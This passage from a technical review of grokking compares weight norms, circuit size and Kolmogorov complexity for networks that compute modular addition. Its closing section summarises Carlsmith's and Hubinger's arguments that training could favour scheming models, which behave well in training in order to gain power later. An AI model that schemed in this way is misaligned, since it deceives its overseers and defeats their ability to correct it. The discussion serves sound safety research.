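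An appendix, first drafted by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, gives a second case in which the neuron survives. The neuron stays active on one input pair, where its activation grows without limit, and memorises that entry of the table. Its strength is also spread equally over the frequencies. The appendix extends the dying-neuron result to gradient descent with a fixed step size and to some smooth versions of ReLU, but not to Adam or to activations that are positive everywhere.

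The counterexample shows that the conclusion He and colleagues reach about dynamics does not hold for every activation and starting point. It doesn't contradict their theorem, which assumes squared activations and small starting weights, or Theorem 7. Memana points out that Theorem 7 needs at least 4(p−1) neurons, and that a single neuron cannot answer every pair correctly. The general results on first-order conditions don't apply, because the loss never approaches zero.

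A wide network can also tolerate some failures, since a dead neuron has no effect on the network's output. The counterexample rules out inferring the behaviour of every neuron directly from the behaviour of one.

### Does training prefer simpler solutions?

Tian's *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* uses algebra to study where training ends. For a quadratic network trained on the full table with squared error, the loss depends on the weights only through certain sums, each of which adds up products of three Fourier coefficients across neurons. The loss is zero if some of these sums equal 1 and all the others equal 0.

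Tian defines two ways to combine networks. One places them side by side, which adds their sums. The other pairs every neuron of one network with every neuron of the other and multiplies their Fourier coefficients, which multiplies the sums. A product is zero if either factor is zero, so two small networks that each satisfy some of the conditions can be combined into one that satisfies them all. For example, multiplying a three-neuron network by a two-neuron network gives a six-neuron solution for one frequency.

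Repeating this for every frequency gives a network with 3(p−1) neurons. A smaller design uses four neurons for each frequency except one, which gets six, for a total of 2p. The four-neuron groups leave an error that is the same for every input, and the six-neuron group cancels it. It does this with output weights that contain other frequencies, so the network does not have the exact form in Theorem 7. A memorising network with p² neurons also reaches zero loss.

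Tian then argues that training with weight decay favours solutions with fewer neurons. If a large solution is the product of a smaller one and another network, a path of zero loss connects the large solution to the smaller one, so weight decay can move the network along it. This doesn't prove that training takes the path, because the norm might rise along the way. Tian also leaves open whether such a path leads from the memorising network to a smaller solution.

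The experiments support part of the argument. Tian trained networks of 512 neurons on 90% of the table for p = 23, 71 and 127. Most frequencies ended with four or six neurons, and about 95% of these groups matched the algebraic constructions. Stronger weight decay led to smaller groups until all the weights collapsed to zero. This trend towards smaller groups agrees with the L2 calculations, in which a quadratic network that needs four neurons per frequency instead of eight can produce 41% more output at the same L2 norm.

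These networks must use every frequency to reach zero squared error, so their doing so is not evidence for margin maximisation. Zero squared error, unlike cross-entropy, requires the network to reproduce one-hot answers up to a constant, and a one-hot vector contains all the frequencies in equal strength.

### Features that change while the loss stays flat

Useful features can also form long before the loss approaches zero. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 ReLU networks with 512 neurons on 80% of the table for p = 31. Before these runs began, they chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. During that interval, every network classified all its training pairs correctly, and its training loss stayed near 1.5, varying by less than 8%. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

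The share of variation in the hidden neurons' activity that depended only on a+b rose from about 2% to about 12%. It would be 40% in a max-margin quadratic network, because squaring also produces waves in a−b, 2a and 2b. At update 6,500, a new output layer fitted to the hidden features using only the training pairs was already 90% accurate on unseen pairs. The networks' own output layers took another 3,000 to 5,000 updates to reach that accuracy.

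The training method was unusual in that every update had a fixed length, however small the gradient, so a flat loss did not slow the weights down. The paper's theorems assume that training starts from specially constructed weights, and Kumar and Sankaranarayanan do not prove that training from random weights reaches them. But the experiments show that a network can learn to generalise at a loss of 1.5, where the theorems about the end of training do not apply.

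### Margin or early dynamics?

Both explanations predict the same shape for a single neuron, because early training raises the same score that the margin proof maximises. Finding sinusoidal neurons with aligned phases is therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other.

The margin cannot explain which frequencies appear in a particular network. Multiplying every number by a fixed non-zero m, modulo p, leaves the addition table unchanged, since ma + mb = m(a+b). This relabelling can change one frequency into another, but it does not affect any norm or margin. At p = 13, for example, the frequency pairs {1, 5}, {2, 3} and {4, 6} all allow exactly the same margin. When the inputs are one-hot and the network trains on the full table, only the starting weights or other randomness in training can decide between these pairs.

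For general groups, irreps are not interchangeable in this way, but Jeong and colleagues' experiments on S5 suggest that the starting weights still matter more than the margin.

Random starting weights could also explain why wide networks use every frequency. If each of the 500 neurons in Morwani and colleagues' network at p = 71 had been randomly assigned one of the 35 frequencies, the probability of any frequency going unused would have been less than one in 50,000. The strength of each frequency is more informative. If the assignment had been random and the neurons had equal norms, the uneven number of neurons per frequency would have reduced the margin by roughly 6% or 7%, and imperfect cancellation between phases would have reduced it further. But the network came close to the theoretical maximum, so later training must have balanced the frequencies. Pressure to increase the margin explains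 that adjustment, which the early dynamics alone cannot explain.

Neither account fully explains why transformers and deeper networks use so few frequencies. In the early theories, each neuron settles on a frequency independently, so a wide network should use nearly all of them. None of these theories covers a shared embedding, which breaks that independence. Maximising the L2 margin might favour fewer frequencies, but the first-order conditions allow many different numbers of them. Researchers could separate the two effects by training the same architecture from the same starting weights under different norm penalties.

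## Is the smallest-norm circuit also the shortest program for modular addition?

A max-margin network reaches a given margin with the smallest norm, so it is simple by that measure whether or not training finds it. In a more familiar sense, a rule is simple if it takes few words to state. Kolmogorov complexity makes this idea precise by measuring the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object, in some fixed programming language. A string of a million ones has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

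For a network that adds modulo p, "shortest" could refer to any of these:

- the shortest program that outputs the table of answers
- the smallest circuit that computes the answers
- the fewest bits that store the network's weights one by one
- the shortest program that prints the network's weights.

The answers differ by several orders of magnitude. Unless a source is named, the figures below are calculated from the formulas for quadratic networks, mostly at p = 71.

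### The table of answers

The expression "(a+b) mod p" is almost a complete program, needing only a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ p bits to specify p, or 6 to 7 bits at p = 71. The length of the fixed part depends on the programming language. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that Kolmogorov complexity is optimal compared with any other computable measure only up to an additive constant. A difference of a few dozen bits between two tables may therefore reflect only the choice of language, but a difference of thousands of bits is hard to attribute to it.

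An arbitrary table at p = 71 has 5,041 entries of 6.15 bits each, or about 31,000 bits. The addition table has a much shorter description, but few tables do, because at most 2^k functions can have a description of k bits or fewer, a limit that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) calls scarcity. Fewer than one table in a thousand can therefore have a description more than 10 bits shorter than the full list.

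### The smallest circuit

If we measure a quadratic network by its number of neurons, the smallest one that adds correctly has two. Let both input lists of a neuron be cos(2πx/p + θ), and write α and β for 2πa/p and 2πb/p. The neuron's square is then

4 cos²((α−β)/2) × cos²((α+β)/2 + θ).

Two neurons can compute the answer, although one cannot, as shown earlier. Two neurons with different phases θ share the first factor, which is never zero when p is odd. The ratio of their squares therefore depends only on a+b mod p, and for almost any two phases it is different for each of the p answers. For each c, we choose the two output weights as a unit vector in the direction of the pair of squares for that answer. The correct answer then always has the highest logit.

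This network has only 426 weights at p = 71, but its margin is tiny. The max-margin network under L2,3 must use all 35 frequencies, and Morwani and colleagues' construction has 280 neurons. The smallest-norm network is therefore far from the smallest circuit.

We could also count logic gates in a circuit that receives a and b in binary. Adding two seven-bit numbers and subtracting 71 if the sum is at least 71 takes fewer than 100 two-input gates, and the number of gates grows in proportion to log p. Almost every possible table needs more than 1,000 gates, because there are far fewer smaller circuits than tables. Modular addition is again very simple by this measure, but the circuit has no sinusoids.

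### Storing the weights one by one

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* gives the number of weights times the bits per weight as an example of a description length. The 280 neurons have 59,640 weights in total. To find how many bits it takes to store them, we need to know how coarsely we can round each one.

Suppose every cosine has amplitude 1 and we round all the weights to the nearest multiple of 0.2. Before rounding, the correct logit is 35 and every wrong one is −0.5, ignoring a common factor of 4. Rounding moves each point (cos, sin) by at most 0.142, so it changes one frequency's contribution to a logit by at most 1.142³ − 1, or about 0.49. Over 35 frequencies, a logit changes by at most about 17.1. After rounding, the correct logit is at least 17.9 and the wrong ones are at most 16.6, so the network answers every pair correctly. Each weight has one of eleven values,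 which fits into four bits, so the total is about 239,000 bits.

That is nearly eight times the length of the table of answers. A circuit with eight neurons at a single frequency takes only about 20,000 bits. Its logits are closer together, so by the same argument it needs 12 bits per weight, but it has only 1,704 weights. However, it needs 6.4 times the L2,3 norm to reach the same margin. Minimising the norm and minimising storage therefore lead to opposite choices about how many frequencies to use.

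### Printing the weights with a program

The 59,640 weights follow a simple pattern, so a program can print them by looping over the frequencies, the eight combinations of phases and the positions from 0 to p−1. The program's length is a constant plus about log₂ p bits, with a few more bits to specify the rounding. This makes it almost as short as the program for the table itself.

No network that computes the modular addition table can have a much shorter description than the table, because a program that prints the weights needs only a fixed amount of extra code to run the network on every pair of inputs and output the answers. But the weights can have a much longer description than the table, as they do in most max-margin networks.

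Among the eight neurons for one frequency, adding an angle s to the phase of every u, an angle t to the phase of every v, and s+t to the phase of every w changes neither the logits nor any neuron's norm. The logits stay the same because the group's output depends on the phases only through cos(α+β−κ), where κ is the angle for the candidate c, and the three shifts cancel. Each frequency therefore has two free angles, which makes 70 at p = 71.

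The construction sets all of these angles to zero, but any other values give the same margin. If we choose each angle at random from 1,024 evenly spaced values, most of the resulting networks need about 700 more bits to describe. Spacing the values more finely adds more bits, without limit. Putting the 280 neurons in a random order can add as many as 1,880 more, again without changing the norm. The max-margin networks therefore form a continuum in which a few have very short descriptions but the typical network has a long one.

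It is reasonable to object to counting these bits, because a description of what the network does can leave out an angle that has no effect on the output. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) construct a code on this principle in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. The code specifies a region of weight settings that all behave almost identically, instead of one exact setting. A larger region takes fewer bits to specify. Free angles enlarge the region, so they shorten the description under this code.

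For a data set of n examples, the length of the description grows as λ log n. The learning coefficient λ measures how fast the region shrinks as we demand closer agreement. It equals half the number of weights when every weight matters independently, and it is smaller when the weights can move in some directions without changing the network's output. Urdshals and colleagues' theorem holds for large n and assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the data's distribution exactly.

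Changing the free angles can therefore change the description length of the weights without changing the norm, but it doesn't necessarily change the description length of the function the network computes.

### A scrambled addition table

Another example distinguishes the norm from the function's description length. Suppose we rename the values of a, the values of b and the answers, using a separate random permutation of the numbers from 0 to 70 for each. In the scrambled addition table, 3 + 4 might be 58.

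Any network for ordinary addition becomes a network for the scrambled table if we reorder the entries of u, v and w to match. The lists still contain the same numbers, so every neuron has the same norm, and the network has the same set of leads. The largest margin is therefore the same for both tables, and so is the max-margin circuit, except that its sinusoids are out of order.

The scrambled table has a much longer description. There are 71! permutations of 71 numbers, so specifying one takes log₂ 71!, or about 338.6 bits, and specifying three takes about 1,016. Some choices give the same table, because the addition table stays the same if we multiply every number by m, shift a by s and b by t, and shift the answer by s+t. There are p²(p−1) = 352,870 such symmetries, which reduces the total by about 18 bits. That leaves about 2^997 different tables, and by the counting argument most of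 them need about 1,000 bits in any language chosen in advance.

Changing the norm would not help, because reordering also leaves unchanged the L2 norm, the ℓ∞ norm (the size of the largest weight) and any other norm that treats all positions in a list alike. The code of Urdshals and colleagues also gives both tables the same length, because reordering the weights does not change the size of a region. Like the kernel methods described earlier, gradient descent and AdamW would learn both tables equally fast, on average, if the inputs were one-hot and the starting weights were drawn independently from the same distribution.

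Kolmogorov complexity includes everything needed to produce the table, so the extra 1,000 bits count. One could also reasonably define simplicity by the underlying rule, which is still addition, and attribute those bits to the labels. The distinction matters in practice because a person already knows the order of the numerals, but one-hot inputs do not contain it. The table's complexity for the person can therefore differ from its complexity for the network by the full length of the relabelling.

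*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves an asymptotic link between the two quantities for networks that run in a loop with fixed-precision weights, so the example doesn't contradict it.

### Norms and bits compared

The table compares the description length of four kinds of table at p = 71 with the L2,3 norm a quadratic network needs to reach margin 1.

| Table of answers | Bits beyond a constant | L2,3 norm for margin 1 |
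|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary function of a, ignoring b | Up to 437 | At most 5.7 |
| Addition | About 6 | 12.9 |
| Scrambled addition | Up to about 1,000 | 12.9 |
| An arbitrary table | Up to about 31,000 | At most 23.6 |

The last norm comes from the lookup-table network. Some networks for arbitrary tables may need less, which would bring them even closer to addition.

For the first row, let the answer be f(a), where f assigns a random number from 0 to 70 to each a. One neuron for each value of a is enough. Each neuron has u equal to x at position a, w equal to y at position f(a), and zeros everywhere else, including all of v. The correct answer then leads by x²y, and the norm needed for a lead of 1 is smallest when x² = 2y². The cube of each neuron's norm is then 3√3/2, or about 2.60. The total for 71 neurons is about 184, and its cube root is 5.7.

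A random function of a takes over 400 more bits to describe than addition but needs less than half the norm, so the two measures rank these tables in opposite orders. A table with a short program can probably also need a large norm. For example, a short program can fill a table with the digits of π in base 71, but the digits have no known pattern that a quadratic network could use, so there is no reason to expect a smaller norm than for a random table.

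For a lookup network, the cube of the L2,3 norm is 2.60 times the number of stored entries, so it is proportional to the size of the table, as a description length would be. For addition the cube is 2,167, the same as for a lookup network that stores 834 entries. Those entries would take about 5,100 bits to write down, whereas the program for addition needs only about 6 bits beyond a constant. The structure of addition therefore lets a quadratic network reduce the cubed norm by about five-sixths relative to the full table, while it lets a program reduce the description length by almost all of it.

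The gap widens as p grows. At p = 997, an arbitrary table takes about 9.9 million bits to describe, but the lookup network's norm is only 2.8 times that of the Fourier circuit. The norm separates addition from a lookup table far less sharply than description length does.

### The best case for agreement

The logits of the max-margin network are the strongest evidence that small norms go with short programs. The proof of Theorem 7 shows that the wrong answers to each input all have equal logits, and that the correct answer's logit exceeds theirs by the same amount on every input.

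These two facts almost determine the logits. The entries of every neuron's output list also add up to zero, so the logits for any input do too. Every max-margin network of norm 1 therefore gives the correct answer a logit of γ*(1 − 1/p) and every wrong answer a logit of −γ*/p, where γ* is the margin.

The max-margin networks thus differ in their weights but all compute the same function, which consists only of the addition table and a scale factor. It is hard to imagine simpler logits that give the right answers. A lookup-table network also produces a multiple of the table, but it needs a larger norm. Most networks that add correctly have logits with extra details that take more bits to describe.

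Using every frequency also avoids having to specify which ones to use. At p = 113 there are about 32 million ways to choose six of the 56 frequencies, so specifying one takes up to 25 bits. This advantage depends on the L2,3 norm, because the L2 norm can favour a small set of frequencies.

Structured tables do have smaller norms in some cases, such as the sums of two or more numbers that we compared with lookup tables earlier. The norm is smaller in these cases because the network's neurons can represent the patterns with small weights, as with sinusoids combined by a square. A program can use any computable pattern, so although a small norm is evidence of one kind of structure, a large norm is only weak evidence that a table has no structure.

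### How well do grokked networks compress?

Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed in general, but any compression method gives an upper bound. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured the compressed size of transformers during training on four modular operations with p = 113. They approximated the weight matrices with matrices of lower rank (built from fewer independent directions), rounded the result, and compressed it with bzip2. They searched for the smallest file whose weights changed the training loss by less than a fixed amount, usually 1.

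In networks trained with regularisation, the compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, the networks never generalised and their compressed size generally stayed high. This agrees with the idea that the general rule is simpler than the memorised examples, but the result depends on how the networks are compressed. Compressing the raw weights with bzip2 gave an almost flat curve, because random detail left over from the start of training made up most of the compressed file. With rounding alone, the rise and fall did not appear in addition networks that had only weight decay.

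The compressed networks were still much longer than the program. DeMoss and colleagues report compression 30 to 40 times better than simple methods. Their one-layer transformer has roughly 230,000 weights, or about 7 million bits at 32 bits each, so a reduction of that size would leave around 200,000 bits. By this rough estimate, the compressed network is larger than the complete addition table for p = 113, which takes 87,000 bits. None of their networks was small enough for a standard bound based on compressed size to guarantee any generalisation.

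DeMoss and colleagues also argue that a small norm is not enough for low complexity. Weight decay keeps weights small but doesn't limit how many digits they have, so they can still store a lot of information. They therefore added random noise to the weights during training, which prevents the network from relying on their exact values, and a penalty that favours low-rank matrices. These networks compressed better than those trained with weight decay alone. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, in *Grokking as Simplification*, had already objected that the L2 norm has no natural interpretation as an amount of information. They proposed instead a measure based on the number of different linear functions a network uses, and found that it had a simpler relationship with the test loss.

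In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimated complexity differently, using a 48-layer transformer at p = 97. They sorted the weights in each layer into four equal-sized groups by value, cut the matrices into 4×4 blocks, and gave each block a complexity score based on how often small random programs produce it. The score fell sharply as the network generalised. Sorting by value removes the overall scale, so the drop was not simply due to weight decay shrinking the weights. But 4×4 blocks reveal only local patterns and repetition, so a long cosine can look complicated block by block even though one line of code can generate it.

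The number of independent directions in each weight matrix is easier to interpret. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) counts how many directions each matrix needs for the network's outputs to stay within 10% of their original values. In 29 transformers that grokked addition modulo 97, this number fell from 27–53 to 8–13. About four frequencies held 90% of the embedding's strength, and each needs a cosine and a sine, which accounts for about eight directions.

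Quadratic networks trained with squared error, by contrast, still needed 122 to 127 of their 128 directions after they had generalised, because they used most of the 48 frequencies. Needing this many directions does not imply high Kolmogorov complexity. At p = 71, the max-margin construction uses 70 of the 71 possible directions in each list, yet a short loop can print it. Rank is therefore a poor guide to program length when a network uses many frequencies in a regular way. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* makes the general point that a code for weights can miss regularities that the weights do not express efficiently.

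Mehendale and Chopra also found evidence against the idea that compression causes grokking. In the transformers, effective rank (a measure of how evenly a matrix's strength is spread over its directions) fell most steeply about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%. Limiting the rank from the start did not make the networks grok sooner. In the quadratic networks, effective rank fell late in training while the norm of the weights grew, and stronger weight decay reduced this fall, so small norm and low rank are different properties.

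*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained on both addition and multiplication were much less compressible. The tests compressed the difference between the final and initial weights. Accuracy fell to chance when only 64 of the 128 directions in each matrix were kept, and also when only the largest half of the individual changes were kept, although these made up 99.3% of the total squared change. However, if weight decay had erased most of the random initial weights, the difference would contain a random component of full rank, which could hide a simpler structure in the final weights.

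The learning coefficient also falls when networks generalise. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) estimated it from the training data alone, in quadratic networks with 1,024 neurons at p = 53. The average over 100 runs rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on unseen pairs increased.

However, its final value grew in proportion to both p and the number of neurons, even though networks of every width learned the same table, so it does not behave like the length of a program. Cullen and colleagues derive a reference value of K(3p−1)/2 for a typical solution with K neurons. For 280 neurons at p = 71, this is 29,680, almost exactly half the number of weights. The exact Fourier circuit is not typical in their sense, because its free angles allow many sets of neurons to produce the same output. Its true coefficient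 may therefore be lower. Their formulas also do not explain the measured fall, because they give at most pK/2 for a memorising network whose hidden neurons stay fixed, which is less than the reference value for the network that generalises.

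## Do general theorems equate small weight norm with short programs?

In quadratic networks, a table with a longer description can need a smaller norm. Musat proved that norm and program length agree for looped networks with fixed-precision weights, provided the function is complex enough. For networks without loops, other theorems link the size of the weights to logical formulas or circuits instead of programs.

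### Musat's theorem

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, rather than once like an ordinary network, and feeds each result back in until it produces a stop signal. In Musat's version, every step also adds one position to the context, the list of positions the network works on, so its memory grows as it runs. Such a network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

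Constant precision means that all weights come from one fixed set of values, however large the network is. If δ is the smallest non-zero magnitude in that set, every weight is either zero or has magnitude at least δ.

Let K be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function in bits. For any power q ≥ 1, consider the sum of |weight|^q over all the weights of a network. Among looped transformers that compute the function, the smallest possible sum satisfies

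smallest sum ∼ δ^q × K / log₂ K,

where ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K grows. With q = 2, the sum is the squared L2 norm. For K = 1,000,000, the right-hand side is about 50,000 δ^q.

At constant precision, this sum is close to a count of the non-zero weights. Each adds at least δ^q, and in Musat's most efficient networks almost all of them have size exactly δ, so the same formula holds for every q.

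### From weights to a program and back

To show that a small norm implies a short program, Musat describes a network by listing its non-zero weights. Neurons with no incoming weights have no effect, so we can delete them first. If N non-zero weights remain, specifying each one's position takes about log₂ N bits. The weights' values take a number of bits at most proportional to the sum above, and a fixed piece of code runs the network. When almost all the weights have size δ, the total is about N log₂ N bits. Since K cannot exceed the length of this program, N must be at least about K/log₂ K. Larger weights only increase the sum.

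For the other direction, Musat stores a program in the positions of the non-zero weights in a b-by-b grid, where k weights equal δ and the rest are zero. If there are at least 2ⁿ such patterns, the grid can store any n-bit program. With b close to n/(log₂ n)², about n/log₂ n non-zero weights are enough when n is large. Each non-zero weight then stores about log₂ n bits through its position alone.

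The network reads the grid with two pointers, one for the current row and one for the current column. At each step, the neuron for row i receives the grid's weight at row i and the current column, minus δ, plus δ if i is the current row. After the ReLU, the current row's neuron outputs that weight and every other neuron outputs zero. The pointers then move to the next position. This part of the network needs a number of weights proportional to b, which is negligible compared with k when n is large.

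A fixed part of the network writes these bits into the context, decodes them and runs the program on the input. This part is the same for every program, so it adds only a constant to the norm. Reading the whole grid takes b² steps, but neither the norm nor Kolmogorov complexity measures running time.

### How large K has to be

The weight count approaches the limiting formula slowly. For a program of n bits, Musat's grid has about n/(log₂ n − 4 log₂ log₂ n) non-zero weights, a formula that is usable only when n is greater than 2¹⁶ = 65,536. For a program of a million bits, it gives about 375,000 weights, while the limiting formula gives 50,000. Other grid sizes would need fewer non-zero weights for short programs, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover them.

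Addition modulo a single prime p is far below this range. Almost all of the length of its shortest program is a constant that depends on the programming language. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* explains that this constant becomes negligible only as complexity grows. Choosing a larger p hardly helps, because a typical p would need nearly 20,000 decimal digits to take 65,536 bits to specify.

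### Why quadratic networks behave differently

A quadratic network applies its hidden layer only once, so it cannot run a stored program step by step. A table that a short program can generate therefore has a small weight norm only if it also happens to be easy to build from squares of sums.

The network's weights can be arbitrarily small, so it can spread them over many small neurons without increasing the L2,3 norm. With constant precision, non-zero weights have a minimum size, so every extra one increases the norm.

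This difference can reverse a ranking. The max-margin construction with eight neurons per frequency has 12p(p−1) weights, nearly all of them non-zero, while the lookup-table network has 6p² non-zero weights. At p = 71, that is about 59,000 against 30,000. The lookup table therefore ranks ahead of the max-margin circuit when we count non-zero weights, but a single-frequency circuit, with about 1,700, ranks ahead of both.

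One-hot inputs also let a quadratic network relabel the numbers without increasing its weight norm. Musat's networks have a fixed alphabet, so when p is large they must represent each number as a string of symbols and store the relabelling. Three random permutations of p numbers take about 3p log₂ p bits to specify, and by the theorem, this corresponds to about 3p non-zero weights. Three permutation matrices also contain 3p ones, one per row, but a quadratic network can merge these matrices into the lists of weights it already has.

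### What the theorem implies for training

Because small norms imply short descriptions, Musat can also bound the error on unseen examples. If a network fits n random training examples perfectly and halts on every other input, its error rate is, with high probability, below roughly (N log₂ N)/n, where N is now the sum of |weight|^q divided by δ^q. This bound does not depend on the network's total size, but it is loose. For N = 50,000, it falls below 1 only with more than 780,000 training examples.

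Musat also shows that minimising the loss plus a norm penalty can compress data almost as well as possible. Compression is measured by the total number of bits needed to describe a function and then the training data given that function. As the tasks become more complex, the minimiser's total approaches the lowest achievable total, although the minimiser may not be the function that achieves it. The penalty's strength has to grow with the logarithm of the lowest total, which is not known in advance, but a rough estimate of it is enough.

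These results concern the global minimum over every architecture and every setting of the weights. Musat lists this as a limitation and does not prove whether training reaches that minimum. Even for quadratic networks, the first-order conditions allow training to end far from the largest L2 margin, and a looped network that has to discover a stored program looks harder.

### Two-layer networks and logical formulas

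A result for a much simpler network is closer to modular addition. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) matches two-layer networks with discrete weights one-to-one with logical formulas. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), gives the details.

The network takes n bits as input and has at least 2^(n−1) hidden ReLU neurons. Each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1, and these weights determine the biases. A neuron with weights (1, −1, 0) computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so it represents the clause "x₁ and not x₂". The output layer joins the clauses with "or" and can negate the result. Formulas of this shape are in disjunctive normal form, and their length is the number of literals (variables or negated variables) they contain.

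Each non-zero first-layer weight corresponds to one literal. The smallest squared norm of the first layer therefore equals the length of the shortest such formula. The equality is exact, not just up to constants or in a limit.

The shortest formula can still be much longer than the shortest program. The parity of k bits is their sum modulo 2, a form of modular addition, and a short loop can compute it for any k. Its shortest formula in disjunctive normal form has k × 2^(k−1) literals, or 448 for seven bits. No function of seven bits needs a longer formula, so parity has the largest minimum norm possible in this network.

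The same happens with larger moduli if the inputs are one-hot. Suppose a separate network for each candidate c decides whether c is the correct answer for the pair (a, b). If a clause is true for two correct pairs, (a, b) and (a′, b′), it is also true for (a, b′), which has a different answer. Each correct pair therefore needs its own clause, with at least one literal per input. This makes 2p literals per candidate and 2p² for the whole table, and negating the formulas does not reduce the total. Any table of answers can be written with 2p² literals, so no table needs more literals than addition, and a lookup table achieves the minimum. This calculation extends Mingard's result by ignoring inputs that are not one-hot.

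This network is the closest to the modular-addition setting, since it has one hidden layer and no loop, and the theorem gives the exact minimum norm for a finite table. Whether addition has a smaller norm than a lookup table depends on the type of neuron. It does when the neurons compute squares of sums, but not when they compute logical clauses.

Mingard tested the effect of weight decay with a random search that accepts or rejects changes to the weights, because gradient descent does not apply directly to discrete weights. The networks had seven input bits and trained on 16 to 96 of the 128 possible inputs. Weight decay greatly improved accuracy on unseen inputs for parities of up to four bits, and for four bits the network found the shortest formula, which has eight clauses. Weight decay did not fix the poor accuracy on parities of six or seven bits. For seven bits, more training data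 lowered accuracy on unseen inputs, because the network kept finding functions simpler than the parity that fitted the training set.

### ResNets and circuit size

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) has a theorem comparing ResNets with circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates that approximate a real-valued function to within an error ε. ResNets are deep networks in which each layer adds its output to its input.

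Jacot does not use the L2 norm. The measure, R, is a weighted sum of the sizes of the weights. A weight counts for more if the signals that reach it can be large, or if the network's output is sensitive to what it passes on. Suppose ω is greater than 1 and η is any small positive number. Up to constants, the theorem has two parts:

- If ResNets can approximate a function with R growing like ε^(1−ω) as the error shrinks, circuits with about ε^(−2ω−η) gates can approximate it too.
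- If circuits of size about ε^(−ω+η) can approximate a function, and the function is smooth enough, ResNets can approximate it with R growing like ε^(1−ω).

"Smooth enough" means Hölder continuous: the output changes by at most a constant times a fixed power of the change in the input. A ResNet with small R always has this property, but a function with a small circuit may not. For example, a step function is easy to compute but discontinuous. The second part also measures error at the worst input and uses a version of circuit size that favours circuits with few layers.

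The factor of 2 in the first exponent comes from pruning. Jacot shows that about R²/ε² randomly chosen connections are enough to reproduce a ResNet's output to within ε. If R is ε^(1−ω), this number is ε^(−2ω). Minimising R therefore guarantees a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest one. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, the one found this way could have up to about a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Jacot suggests that the gap may be this large only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular.

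A small circuit is also a weaker notion of simplicity than a short program. Jacot points out that the two differ most when a program runs for many more steps than its length, because a circuit has to lay out every step separately.

The theorem gives little information about modular addition. It describes how circuit size grows as the error shrinks, but some circuit computes any finite table exactly, so the size stops growing. Addition and an arbitrary table then differ only in the constants, which the theorem leaves unspecified. With one-hot inputs, relabelling the numbers rewires a circuit without adding gates, so circuit size does not depend on the labels, and neither does the norm of a quadratic network.

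### Random weights and random programs

A bias towards short programs could also arise without any minimisation, if random weights were already likely to compute simple functions. Solomonoff's universal prior, a standard ideal in the theory of prediction, weights each program of length L by 2^(−L). *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, an informal discussion, argues that exponentially more programs of a fixed length implement a simple hypothesis than a complicated one, and treats a network's weight settings as the counterpart of programs.

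Musat finds that the correspondence between small weight norm and short programs does not follow for looped transformers whose weights are drawn independently from one distribution. As the network grows, the expected number of non-zero weights either increases without limit or approaches a finite value μ. In the first case, the probability of a small norm tends to zero. In the second, the non-zero weights are so sparse that they almost never connect to an output. If the network has d weights, the probability that it ever produces any output is at most about 2μ²/d. For μ = 100 and a billion weights, this bound is about 0.00002.

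A prior defined directly from the smallest norm fails for another reason. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, but the norm grows only like K/log₂ K, so probabilities that fall exponentially with the norm have an infinite sum. Musat calls these negative results partial. Random weights of the first kind might still produce a useful prior over programs, and networks of random size remain unexplored.

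Networks without loops always return an answer, which removes one of these problems, but random weights can still produce trivial functions. In the ternary network, a random clause is true on a given input with probability (2/3)^n. With 2^(n−1) neurons, about (4/3)^n/2 clauses are true on each input, which is about 158 for n = 20. Nearly every random network of that size therefore computes a constant function.

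Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a more useful bias in networks with continuous weights. They sampled random weights for ten-layer networks with seven input bits, and estimated the complexity of each network's list of 128 outputs with a compression algorithm. With moderate random weights, the probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which approximately offset the larger number of complex functions. Networks with weights eight times larger had a weaker bias. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, they were also much less accurate on the unseen inputs when the target function was simple.

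## What follows for the argument that training favours scheming models because they are simple?

A bias towards simple functions is usually welcome, because simple rules tend to generalise. Some AI safety researchers worry that the same bias could favour scheming models, which behave well during training because they expect this to help them gain power or keep their goals later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examined the arguments for expecting such models and estimated a probability of about 25% that scheming would result if developers used standard methods to train a goal-directed model, somewhat more capable than humans, on long real-world tasks.

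A model can scheme only if it understands that it is in training and has goals that extend beyond the period over which training rewards it. Good behaviour in training must also be an effective way to pursue those goals.

### The simplicity argument

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) gives a detailed version of the argument. It compares models that all understand what their trainers want and behave perfectly in training. Some value the intended goal itself, while schemers have a long-term goal of their own. Hubinger assumes that each model consists of knowledge of the world, a procedure for finding good plans, and a goal. All the models need much the same knowledge and planning, so they differ mainly in their goals.

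A more complicated intended goal has a longer description. A schemer's goal can be anything long-term, such as collecting gold coins, so its description can stay short. If training favours short descriptions, it should favour schemers once the intended goal is complicated enough.

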